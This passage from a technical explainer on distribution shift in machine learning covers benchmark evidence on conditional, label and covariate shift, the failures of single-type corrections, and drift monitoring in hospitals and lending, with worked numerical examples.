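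Chen and Xia use their measure in an upper bound on the model's target error, which remains valid even when the measure counts differences between neighbours. Identifying the kind of shift from the matched comparison depends on the assumption that a 20-year-old is a fair stand-in for a 15-year-old. Records of younger patients from the source period could test that assumption, but if the hospital never collected any, new labels from the target can't replace them.

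## What kinds of shift do real datasets show?

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called WhyShift to find out how common each kind of shift is in *tabular data*, which come in rows and columns, like patient records. They concluded that most large drops in performance on such data come from conditional shifts.

### Drops between states, cities and years

WhyShift uses US census and traffic records. Its models use between 7 and 47 inputs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has recently moved house or has public health insurance, whether a road accident is severe, or whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. For each task, Liu and colleagues trained models on data from one state, city or year and tested them on data from others. They then used DISDE to divide the drop in accuracy of a tuned XGBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees, into separate terms, and added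 together the two terms for changes in the inputs.

They chose places and years because the demographic groups in older benchmarks seemed to involve little conditional shift. To check this, they trained a model on the largest group in a dataset, such as white men, applied it to the smallest, such as non-white women, and calculated the *relative regret*:

relative regret = (source model's error on the target) / (best possible error on the target) − 1

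If the source model is wrong for 22% of target cases and the best model for the target is wrong for 20%, the relative regret is 10%. Relative regret was small in all five benchmarks tested, two of which used the same census tasks as WhyShift. The kind of shift researchers find therefore depends partly on how they divide the data.

The table shows the split for seven natural pairs. The South Dakota result comes from the first version of Liu and colleagues' paper. The last two columns give the drop multiplied by each share.

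| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift | Points from conditional shift | Points from input shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Income | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Taxi rides | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0 |
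| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 5.6 |

Changed inputs reduced accuracy more between Nebraska and Louisiana than between 2010 and 2017, even though they account for only 38% of the first drop and 87% of the second. The 100% for taxi rides means that the two input terms add up to about zero, either because the new inputs were no harder to predict or because the terms cancelled. Rides in Bogotá may still have different inputs from rides in New York.

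Liu and colleagues also constructed an input shift as a control, drawing 80% of the source data from younger Californians and 80% of the target data from older ones. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points. DISDE attributed none of this to conditional shift, so the method doesn't attribute every loss of accuracy to conditional shift.

### What the headline percentage counts

Liu and colleagues give two accounts of how common conditional shift is. In the introduction, they write that 80% of the 169 drops larger than eight points were mainly due to conditional shift. In the results, they attribute over half of the drop to conditional shift in 87.2% of the pairs, and over 60% of it in 70.2%. Namkoong, a co-author, repeats the 80% figure in the slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, but calls it an "initial conjecture" that conditional shifts are more prominent.

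An appendix clears up part of the confusion by showing that 169 is the total number of pairs, whatever the size of their drop: 50 targets for each of the three census tasks, 13 for accidents, three for taxi rides and three for the comparison over time. The two more precise percentages apply only to the pairs that lost more than eight points, and the appendix doesn't give their number. Neither percentage is possible with 169 pairs, since 147 of them would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. Of the numbers up to 169, only 47, 94 and 141 could produce both percentages. The 80% lies between the other two figures and may refer to a different threshold.

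On any of these figures, most of the large drops in this collection came mainly from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. This doesn't show that most shifts are conditional. A model can cope with a large input shift if it is also accurate on the new inputs, so a cut-off at eight points tends to exclude input shifts. The 2010 to 2017 pair is the only natural one in the table whose drop came mainly from a change in inputs, and that drop, 6.4 points, is below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues also plotted pairs with drops above five points from a wider set of 22 settings, and describe conditional shift as prevalent there too, but this selection also leaves out harmless shifts.

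The pairs are also less varied than they might seem, because 150 of the 169 come from three census tasks, each with a single source state. If something is unusual about public insurance in Nebraska, it affects all 50 pairs for that task.

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using every state as a source for each of the three census tasks, which gave 7,650 pairs. They plotted the split only for the 500 worst pairs in each task, so the plots don't show what a typical pair looks like, but another of their results gives a hint. They converted each census record to text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained small neural networks on those lists. They then continued the training with 32 labelled cases from the target state. On the insurance task, this improved performance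 by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs and 1.2 points across all 2,550.

The other 2,050 pairs must therefore have gained only about 0.2 points on average. This is consistent with severe conditional shift being concentrated in a minority of pairs, but the evidence is indirect because 32 labels can correct only fairly crude changes.

### Drops that follow the label frequencies

A second benchmark points to a different component. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas including health, finance and education. It measures how much the accuracy of 19 types of model falls on a different population, such as students at other schools or patients with another type of insurance.

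They also selected tasks where the shift does harm, since every task had to show a statistically significant change in accuracy for well-tuned ordinary models. But they set no minimum size for the change, and most of the drops are modest. The median is 5.1 points, and only four tasks exceed Liu and colleagues' cut-off of eight points. Predicting income in a different region of the US reduced accuracy by just 1.25 points, compared with 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico.

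The drop in accuracy from source to target was strongly related to the change in P(Y). Source accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with target accuracy, and source accuracy and the change in P(Y) together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. All models for a task face the same change in P(Y), so this fit is based on only 15 different changes, which makes it less conclusive. Gardner and colleagues describe their analysis of the separate components as exploratory.

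These results can be consistent with WhyShift's. A change in P(Y) usually changes P(Y|X) too, as it did in the outbreak, so it appears as a conditional shift in a decomposition by X. In WhyShift's data, for example, about 41% of the people from California earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of those from Puerto Rico, although the two populations have a similar mix of sex and race. If this were a pure label shift, everyone's odds of a high income would be about 5.9 times lower in Puerto Rico, and a person with a 50% chance in California would have about a 15% chance there.

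The label frequencies matter a lot here. The California model was right for about 72% of people in Puerto Rico, while predicting a low income for everyone would have been right for 89%. Liu and colleagues don't report a decomposition by Y, which would help to show how much of the drop label shift explains.

TableShift doesn't establish label shift either. Gardner and colleagues use the term for any change in P(Y), and they acknowledge that this is looser than usual. An input shift also changes P(Y) if the newly common inputs carry a different risk. Accuracy can also depend on P(Y) simply because a model is more accurate for one class than the other. If a model is right for 60% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones, its accuracy falls from 88% to 77.5% when prevalence rises from 20% to 50%. Methods designed to withstand changes in P(Y) didn't remove the correlation in TableShift.

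### Does a better model on the source stay better on the target?

Results also seem to differ between benchmarks on whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found a strong linear trend, but Liu and colleagues trained 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each for every source-target pair and found that the trend was often weak. Source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy for the constructed age shift and 75% for the change from 2010 to 2017, but only 19% for California to Puerto Rico and 4% for accidents in California and Oregon.

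The different study designs may explain this. TableShift's trend combines 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in both populations, which is enough to produce a correlation. Liu and colleagues compared models within a single pair of populations, which is closer to a hospital's choice when it selects a model. They conclude that the trend does not hold under conditional shift. The pattern is not perfectly regular, since source accuracy explained 51% of the variation for taxi rides, where conditional shift accounted for the whole drop, and much less for accidents, where it accounted for 60%.

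Some of the 22 algorithms use *distributionally robust optimization*, which trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within some distance of the source. The developer must choose that distance and how to measure it. Liu and colleagues found these methods competitive on the house-moving and taxi pairs and the constructed age shift, but not on the other pairs. The methods' results also depended heavily on how they were configured.

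Namkoong's slides suggest why such training is unreliable. In an analysis of about 10,000 such models, the type of model mattered more than the set of distributions it was trained to withstand, and tree ensembles did much better than the alternatives. The worst-case distributions also didn't match the real target states, and protection against one shift is of limited use if the actual shift is different. Namkoong argues that developers often choose the set of distributions for mathematical convenience.

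### How missing variables produce conditional shift

Liu and colleagues suspect that conditional shifts are common in tabular data because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. Let U be such a variable, and suppose that the probability of the outcome given both X and U is the same in source and target. The change in the probability given X alone is then:

Q(Y|x) − P(Y|x) = Σ_u [Q(u|x) − P(u|x)] P(Y|x,u)

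If U is a yes-or-no variable, the conditional shift caused by leaving it out is the change in how common U is among people with input x, multiplied by the effect of U on their risk. If either factor is zero, leaving U out causes no conditional shift.

As an example, suppose a hospital records whether patients have a cough but not whether they smoke. Half of smokers have a cough, compared with 10% of non-smokers. Smokers have a 30% risk of a disease and non-smokers a 10% risk, whether or not they cough. The hospital then starts to serve an area where 40% of patients smoke instead of 20%:

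| Component | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1), patients with a cough | 18% | 26% |
| P(Y=1), patients with the disease | 14% | 18% |
| P(Y=1∣X=1), disease among those with a cough | 21% | 25% |
| P(X=1∣Y=1), cough among those with the disease | 27% | 37% |

Only the share of smokers has changed, but all four components of the recorded data are different. Among patients with a cough, the share of smokers rose from 56% to 77%. Smoking raises risk by 20 points, so this rise increases these patients' risk by about four points. If the hospital recorded smoking, the same event would be a covariate shift.

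Butler and colleagues call this a *confounder shift*, because the hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, and they consider it a particularly important kind of mixed shift in healthcare. It also limits what we can conclude from any count of conditional shifts. The 89% for Puerto Rico depends on the nine census variables used as well as on the two economies, so another choice of variables could give a different figure.

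Liu and colleagues' best evidence for their explanation is that adding English proficiency to the inputs removed most of the drop between California and Puerto Rico. Namkoong presents language as the missing variable behind the shift, but the result could have another explanation. If people in California with limited English tend to earn less, a model trained there will predict lower incomes for them, and would do the same for much of the population of mainly Spanish-speaking Puerto Rico. Those predictions could be right even if the local economy was the real cause of the low incomes there. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would have to compare people in both places who match on English proficiency and all the other inputs.

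Zeng and colleagues added information about the place instead of the person by giving their networks a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia. On the insurance task, with 32 target cases for training, this raised the F1 score by an average of 1.4 points across all pairs and 1.7 points in the worst 500. The gain is consistent with the idea that census tables omit local conditions, but it is small, and one description per state can't show which residents those conditions affect.

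### Several changes at once in medical data

Butler and colleagues state that shifts in several components at once are "more common than not" in healthcare. Gardner and colleagues write that almost all real shifts mix changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X). Neither group supports its claim with a count. The argument for both claims rests largely on how medical data are produced, and Butler and colleagues give many examples of this.

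Some shifts come from differences between patients. A model developed on hospital admissions may give wrong probabilities in general practice. Fewer patients there have the disease, which changes P(Y), and those who do tend to be at an earlier stage and may have milder symptoms, which changes P(X|Y).

Other shifts come from changes in measurement. A clinic might train a model on body mass index measured by staff and then apply the model to self-reported values. The recorded values change, and so does the risk at each value, even though nobody's weight or health has changed.

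More sensitive diagnostic tests can raise the survival rate at each stage of a disease without changing overall survival, which is known as the Will Rogers phenomenon. Suppose 100 cancer patients are classified as early stage, of whom 80 have a 90% chance of survival and 20 have a 60% chance because of small tumours that doctors can't yet see. Another 100 patients are classified as late stage and have a 40% chance. A better scanner finds the small tumours, so doctors reclassify those 20 patients as late stage. Survival rises from 84% to 90% among early-stage patients and from 40% to about 43% among late-stage patients. The scanner alone has changed both the distribution of stages, P(X), and survival given stage, P(Y|X), while overall survival, P(Y), stays at 62%.

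The definitions of labels can also change. The criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs, so a different set of patients now counts as having it. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the standard ICD-10 list until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. The meaning of the labels changed while the epidemic was also changing who came to hospital.

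Fewer cases have been measured. Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model between two hospitals and found losses both from changed inputs and from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. TableShift has seven health tasks, including sepsis, diabetes and deaths in intensive care, with drops between 3.4 and 6.3 points. All seven would fall below WhyShift's eight-point cut-off, and WhyShift covers only economic and traffic data, so its percentages are a poor basis for guessing what share of medical shifts are conditional.

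### Are conditional shifts rarer in images and text?

Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shifts to be less common in images and text than in tabular data. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the photograph contains nearly everything that determines its label. A photograph of a cat would have the same label in another country, but two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn very different amounts if they live in different countries.

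The formula for missing variables supports this reasoning. If the input determines the outcome, so that P(Y|x,u) is 0 or 1 and the same for every u, then a change in the hidden variable has no effect on P(Y|x). Hidden variables can matter much more in census models. The California income model was wrong for almost one in five people even in California, which suggests that its nine inputs leave much about income undetermined.

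This argument rests on how labels are made, not on measurement, since WhyShift contains no images or text. It also depends on where the labels come from. If a radiologist decides from the X-ray alone whether a patient has pneumonia, the relation between X-ray and label can change only when radiologists change their criteria. If the label comes from a later laboratory test, the X-ray may not settle the diagnosis, and an outbreak can raise the probability of disease for the same image. In text, the relation can also change when the same words mean different things to different people. Butler and colleagues note that language models trained on Western medical data can fail on local dialects and on other cultures' descriptions of symptoms.

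We can't tell from existing image and text benchmarks how common each kind of shift is, because their creators didn't sample shifts at random. *Wilds* (2020), a widely used collection of real shifts, includes only datasets with a large gap between performance on familiar and new data. Liu and colleagues add that such benchmarks don't include an analysis of which components changed.

When people label images by eye, a team can directly test the assumption that the labelling criteria stayed the same. It can mix old and new images, hide where each came from, and ask the same people to relabel them all. If the new labels agree with the original ones equally well for both sets, there is little sign that the criteria changed. If agreement is much lower for one set, a drop in accuracy that looks like the effect of a new camera or scanner may partly come from a change in what the labels mean.

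## What goes wrong when a mixed shift is corrected as if it were one kind?

Real shifts often change several components at once, but most methods that adapt a model without target labels assume that only one has changed. They take some quantity from the source data and assume it still holds in the target. If it doesn't, the corrected model can have larger errors on the target than the uncorrected one. Because the correction uses no target labels, the analyst may see no sign of the mistake.

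### What three common corrections hold fixed

*Weighting examples by input frequency* holds P(Y|X) fixed. When the symptom rises from 32% to 50% of patients, the hospital can use the importance weights described earlier to retrain its model or to estimate prevalence. The estimate is 28%. Because every record keeps its old diagnosis, half of the weighted patients with the symptom are sick, even if that share has changed in the target.

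*Re-estimating class frequencies from the confusion matrix* assumes that the model's error rates within each class have not changed, which is true under label shift. If a model that flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones now flags 50% of all patients, the implied prevalence is (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 50%. The hospital then multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor. If the error rates have changed, dividing by the difference between the two flag rates magnifies the mistake. In the allergy season, the share of healthy patients flagged rises by 22.5 points while prevalence stays at 20%, so the estimate is 0.8 × 22.5/0.6 = 30 points too high. With a weaker model whose flag rates for sick and healthy patients differ by only 20 points, a rise of five points would make the estimate 20 points too high.

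*Making learned features look alike* means training a neural network so that its internal features predict the outcome in the source but can't be used to tell which population an input came from. This holds the relation between features and outcome fixed. It also requires useful features that have the same distribution in both populations, and these may not exist if class frequencies have changed. When the features match perfectly, the model flags the same share of patients in both populations. Its error rate in each population is at least the gap between that share and the prevalence there, so the two error rates add up to at least the change in prevalence, which is 30 points in the outbreak. A model that made no errors before the outbreak would be wrong for at least 30% of patients during it.

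### Two opposite mistakes about the same patients

Suppose the hospital has seen the share of patients with the symptom rise to 50% but has no new diagnoses, so it can't tell label shift from covariate shift. It treats every patient whose risk is above 15%, which makes sense if missing a sick patient is as bad as treating about 5.7 healthy ones (0.85/0.15). Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive such thresholds from how harmful each kind of error is in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

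If there is an outbreak but the hospital assumes covariate shift, it estimates prevalence at 28% when it is really 50%, and the risk for patients without the symptom at 5.9% when it is really 20%. It therefore treats only patients with the symptom and misses the 20% of sick patients who don't have it.

If the shift is covariate shift but the hospital assumes label shift, it estimates prevalence at 50% instead of 28%, and the risk for people without the symptom at 20% instead of 5.9%. It therefore treats everyone, including healthy people without the symptom, who make up 47% of all patients and whom it should have left untreated. Another 25% of patients are healthy people with the symptom, whom it would treat under either assumption.

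The table shows the results per 100 patients. The last column counts each missed patient as 5.7 needless treatments.

| True shift | Assumed shift | Whom the hospital treats | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients treated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Label | Everyone | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Label | Covariate | Those with the symptom | 10 | 10 | 67 |
| Covariate | Covariate | Those with the symptom | 3 | 25 | 42 |
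| Covariate | Label | Everyone | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The damage depends on the treatment threshold. With any threshold between 20% and 50%, the hospital would treat exactly the patients with the symptom under either assumption, so choosing the wrong one would change its records but not who is treated. Flores and colleagues point out that, in general, good decisions require accurate probabilities only near the threshold.

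The hospital can't run both corrections and safely assume that the true prevalence lies between the two estimates. In one of the mixed shifts described earlier, where a covariate shift follows a milder outbreak, the true prevalence is 40%, which is between the estimates of 28% and 50%. But in the allergy season the true prevalence is still 20%, so both corrections replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

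### Class-frequency estimates under the wrong shift

González and colleagues measured how large such errors are on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained classifiers on 5,000 reviews to tell positive from negative, then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They varied the mix of products, the share of positive reviews, or both.

The table compares four of their methods. Counting predictions makes no correction. Averaging the model's probabilities is accurate under covariate shift if those probabilities are right. The confusion-matrix method and SLD both assume label shift. SLD alternates between updating the class frequencies and updating each review's probability until the two agree. Half the training reviews were positive. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

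| Change in products | Positive share in target | Count predictions | Average probabilities | Confusion matrix | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| All electronics to all books | 50% | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Share of books up 50 points | 75% | 9.3 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| All electronics to all books | 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 23.6 |
| All electronics to all books | 25% | 2.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 13.3 |

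SLD was the best of the four when only the positive share changed and the worst when only the products changed. In the second case its average error was 20 points, nearly twice the error with no correction. Estimating the positive share from four randomly chosen reviews with known labels would have given a slightly smaller average error, about 19 points.

The two rows that combine a positive share of 75% with a change in products are mixed shifts. With the smaller change in products, the methods that assume label shift still did much better than the others. With a complete switch from electronics to books, all four methods were off by more than 20 points.

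Making no correction worked best in the last row, apparently by luck. The errors in the other rows suggest that a classifier trained on electronics reviews misses many positive book reviews. Counting predictions also tends to overestimate a class that has become rarer, and here the two errors nearly cancelled.

González and colleagues found a similar coincidence when they changed only the number of positive book reviews, which breaks the label-shift assumption because positive reviews as a group no longer look the same. The methods that correct for label shift got worse, while uncorrected methods improved. An accurate estimate on one target sample is therefore weak evidence that the method's assumption holds. When they instead changed how many stars counted as positive, every method became less accurate as the definitions of positive moved further apart.

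*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) found the same reversal with language models that classify reviews. The experiment gradually replaced reviews from one website with reviews from another while keeping about half of them positive. Three methods that assume label shift, including SLD, were usually less accurate than counting predictions. Averaging the predicted probabilities was more accurate than any of these.

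An analyst who suspects both kinds of shift might apply two corrections in turn. Moreo tried several such combinations to improve the models' probabilities. Under covariate shift, a correction designed for that shift followed by SLD gave extremely large errors. Under label shift, SLD's average rank among 16 methods worsened from 5.7 to 7.8 when a label-shift correction came first. Moreo suggests that SLD needs probabilities that are right for the source, but the earlier correction has already adjusted them to the target. This can lead to overcorrection, as in the outbreak example, where multiplying the odds by four gives the correct risks of 80% and 20%, but doing it again raises them to 94% and 50%.

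### How aligning features moved the loss

Cai and colleagues used their decomposition to examine a feature-alignment method, the domain adversarial neural network (DANN). The task was to classify land use from satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the proportion of images from each region of the world differed between the two sets.

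DANN trains the network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. It rewards features that help predict the source labels, and penalizes features from which a domain classifier can tell source from target. The researchers divided the loss of accuracy using the features in the network's second-to-last layer in place of X, and compared DANN with ordinary training:

| Part of the accuracy loss, in points | Ordinary training | DANN |
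|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| New inputs | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN reduced the two input terms as intended, from a combined 7.4 points to 1.7. But the relation term rose by 5.3 points, with a standard error of only 0.4 for each model's estimate, and DANN was no more accurate on the target images. Its total loss could still be slightly smaller because each model's loss is measured from its own source accuracy.

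Both models used the same images, so the relationship between images and land use was the same for both. DANN changed which details of an image the features preserve. A network can make the features of old and new images similar by discarding details that distinguish them, and some of those details may also indicate land use. Images with the same features can then have different labels in the source and the target. Cai and colleagues suggest that perhaps the features shouldn't have been indistinguishable. The mix of regions had changed, so the frequencies of different land uses may have changed too, which would make complete alignment harmful for the reason given earlier. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it covers only one method on one dataset.

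The same problem can affect *test-time adaptation*, which updates a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. One form re-centres the network's internal features by subtracting each batch's average. Suppose one feature averages −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and the model diagnoses the disease when the feature is above zero. If half the patients in a batch are sick, the average is zero, so re-centring changes nothing and the model misses 2% of the sick patients. If 90% are sick, the average is 0.8. Subtracting it lowers the sick patients' average to 0.2, so the model misses 34% of them.

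Re-centring would have been exactly right if a new scanner had added 0.8 to every patient's value. The batch average is the same in both cases, so an adaptation method that uses only the average has to assume one of them.

### Synthetic consumers: the wrong people or the wrong answers

Some companies have a language model answer surveys as a panel of different consumers. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, adapt the decomposition of Cai and colleagues to these panels. A panel may have the wrong mix of consumers, or the model may answer incorrectly on their behalf. Reweighting the panel can fix the mix, but not the answers.

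Correcting only the mix can even increase the total error. Suppose young city dwellers make up 60% of a panel but only 30% of a company's customers. Half of the young city dwellers among the customers would buy a product, but the model predicts 30%. For everyone else, the model correctly predicts 20%. Among all customers, 29% would buy the product. The panel's estimate is 26%, and reweighting lowers it to 23%. The error doubles because reweighting removes the panel's excess of young city dwellers, which had partly offset the model's underestimate of their interest.

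Correcting only the answers can increase bias for some groups. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which a correction for the whole population reduced bias for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%.

They propose that a company decide separately for each question and group of customers whether to trust the panel, correct it or abandon it. Trusting it requires human answers to that question that nobody used to build the panel. Correcting it requires a list of everyone the company invited to a human survey, a record of who responded, and the respondents' answers. It also requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone responds does not depend on what they would answer, and that everyone has some chance of responding.

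The correction combines a model of who responds with a model of what people answer, and also uses the language model's predictions. In simulations, the bias stayed below 0.03 when either model was right. However, when only the model of the answers was right, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in as few as 88% of runs. When people's decision to respond depended on the missing answer itself, the bias was about 0.233, and the intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of runs.

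Tigre and Souto found the same contrast when they hid some of the human answers in two real datasets. The non-response was still artificial, because neither dataset records whom the original researchers invited. These tests show how the correction behaves when its assumptions hold or fail, but not how often those assumptions hold in consumer research.

### The case for single-type corrections

Correcting for one kind of shift is often all a team can do. Covariate-shift weights need only unlabelled target inputs and a domain classifier, and a label-shift correction needs only the source confusion matrix and the target predictions. Choi notes that a correction has no general quantity to hold fixed when inputs and outcomes shift jointly, so the analyst must add further structure or aim for robustness instead. Robust training doesn't require the analyst to name one kind of shift, but its results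 in the WhyShift benchmark were inconsistent.

A correction can also give a useful answer when its assumption is wrong. In the mixed shift where the share of books rose by 50 points, SLD's average error was 3.1 points. An analyst would have to label about 100 of the 500 reviews in each sample to match that. Moreo found that one new calibration method worked reasonably well under covariate shift even though it assumes label shift.

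Recognizing a mixed shift takes more labels than choosing between two pure ones. Among patients with the symptom, about 20 diagnoses are enough to distinguish a risk of 50% from one of 80%. But in the mixed shift where prevalence rose to 40%, these patients' risk is 68%. At 80% power and the 5% significance level, ruling out a risk of 50% then takes about 56 diagnoses, and ruling out 80% takes about 100. With fewer labels, a mixed model may fit the sample better but predict worse than a single-type correction that is slightly wrong.

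### Matching the remedy to what changed

The table adds label shift to the remedies listed earlier for the terms of the decomposition, and shows what each remedy can't fix.

| What changed | Remedy | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but difficult inputs became more common | Reweight the source data and retrain | Any change in P(Y∣X) |
| Inputs appeared that were rare or absent in the source | Collect and label cases of that kind | Changes among familiar inputs |
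| Class frequencies changed, but each class looks the same | Re-estimate the frequencies and adjust the probabilities | Any change in P(X∣Y) |
| The same inputs lead to different outcomes for another reason | Label target cases and retrain, or add a missing input | Faults in the new labels |

A changed P(Y|X) doesn't always call for retraining. After an outbreak, adjusting the model's predicted probabilities is enough, but a new variant with different symptoms requires retraining on new diagnoses. The hospital should check whether symptoms have changed among sick patients or among healthy ones before it pays for enough diagnoses to retrain. The earlier census experiments give limited support to choosing a remedy for each component of a shift.

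If several components have changed, the hospital should first fix any fault in how it records symptoms or diagnoses, since every other remedy would build that fault into the model. It can then start with a correction that takes little effort and use its labels to find where that correction fails.

### Checking a correction before use

Checking the inputs alone can't show whether the risks that result from weighting are right. Besides the balance check described earlier, Choi proposes multiplying together the covariate weights of new patients as they arrive. A large product is evidence that the weighted source data describe the new inputs better than the unweighted data do. With the hospital's weights of 1.56 for patients with the symptom and 0.74 for the others, the product reaches 20 after about 43 patients. It takes equally long in the outbreak, under covariate shift and in the allergy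 season, so it can't distinguish between them.

A small labelled sample can test the risks themselves. The hospital first writes down what each correction predicts, then diagnoses random patients from each symptom group:

| Sick patients expected | Of 20 with the symptom | Of 20 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate-shift correction | 10 | 1 |
| Label-shift correction | 16 | 4 |
| Mixed shift, prevalence 40% | 14 | 2 |
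| Allergy season | 6 | 2 |

If 17 of the 20 patients with the symptom are sick, the covariate-shift correction is almost certainly wrong. If 13 are sick, the sample can't rule out either correction, and the hospital needs more diagnoses. The hospital should also count how many sick patients it would have missed and how many healthy ones it would have treated under each correction, because two corrections that give different risks may lead to the same decisions. It must run this check on patients whose diagnoses it didn't use to build the correction.

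The same kind of sample can repair an estimate of prevalence, even if the correction behind it is wrong. Suppose there is an outbreak and the hospital has assumed covariate shift, so its average predicted risk is 28%. It diagnoses a random sample of 100 of its patients and compares the share who are sick with their average predicted risk. On average, the share is 22 points higher, and adding this difference to 28% gives the correct prevalence of 50%. The standard error is about 4.1 points, compared with 5.0 points for an estimate from the 100 diagnoses alone and 4.0 points if the predicted risks had been right, so the wrong assumption reduces precision only slightly. However, this corrects only the overall prevalence. To correct the risks it uses to decide treatment, the hospital has to make the same comparison separately for patients with and without the symptom, which leaves fewer diagnoses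 for each estimate.

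## What has shift monitoring found in hospitals, lending and commerce?

Most monitoring studies use real operational data but simulate the shifts, because researchers who create a shift know which alarms are right. Very few follow a detector through an unplanned change. One of these few covers chest X-rays at a Canadian hospital system as COVID-19 arrived.

### A real shift: chest X-rays and COVID-19

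Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners in Ontario, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. A neural network predicted 14 kinds of finding from each image. In March 2020, it was obvious to radiologists that a previously uncommon pattern of lung opacities was spreading rapidly and that visits for other diseases were falling.

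The researchers compared 500 images from a 30-day window with 500 from an earlier 30-day window, with a 30-day gap between them, and moved both windows forward through time. They ran an MMD test on features from an autoencoder combined with the network's outputs. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Some delay was unavoidable because the window first had to fill with new images. When patient numbers fell, the researchers extended the window until it held 500 images, as a monitor in real use would have to do.

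The network's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. The result also means that a hospital can't rely on drift alone to tell whether its model still works. But the stable AUROC doesn't prove that the shift was harmless, because a model can rank cases as well as before while its predicted probabilities become wrong. Software also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, which the pandemic may have changed too.

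### Simulated shifts in X-rays and retinal photographs

Kore and colleagues also simulated shifts by replacing between 5% and 50% of a target sample with images from one group of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5% replacement with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the replacement had to reach 30%. This is partly because the 5% replacement nearly doubled the share of young patients, from 6% to about 11%, while the 30% replacement raised the share of older patients only from 62% to about 73%. A group's rarity can't be the whole explanation, however, because the test detected an increase in inpatients, the largest class of patient, more easily than one in outpatients.

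Detecting a shift depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers added men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images, and with 4,000 images it reached significance only when 40% were replaced. The arrival of COVID-19 must have been a large change, since 500 images were enough to reveal it. Trillium's data contain about 130 usable X-rays per day on average, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month, and much longer at a smaller hospital.

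Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated shifts in 130,486 photographs of the retina. Their model was built to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Across all patients, it found about 66% of the cases serious enough to refer to a specialist. They then assembled target samples, each from a single group of patients, and tested them for shift with a domain classifier. The table shows how many training images from each population the classifier needed to detect the shift in a further 500 images.

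| Patients in the target | Share of serious cases the model finds | Training images needed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54% | 100 | 100% |
| Asian | 60% | 500 | 100% |
| African descent | 63% | 500 | 100% |
| With other diseases present | 82% | 500 | 100% |
| One sex only | about 66% | 30,000 | 79% |

The shift that was hardest to detect would barely have affected the model, which finds about the same share of serious cases in men and women. That is reassuring but partly a coincidence, because a domain classifier detects visible differences between images, not the model's errors. The classifier also readily detected the shift to patients with other diseases, although the model finds more of the serious cases in that group. All the tests had false alarm rates close to the chosen significance level. The simulated shifts are extreme, since a real clinic rarely switches to a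 single group of patients.

### The population stability index

Lenders use models called scorecards to rank applicants by credit risk. A common way to monitor the scores is the *population stability index* (PSI). The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of applicants in a reference period, pᵢ, with its current share, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

A band adds nothing if its share hasn't changed, and a positive amount if it has. The total equals the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the old and new shares, one in each direction. Here is a small example:

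| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

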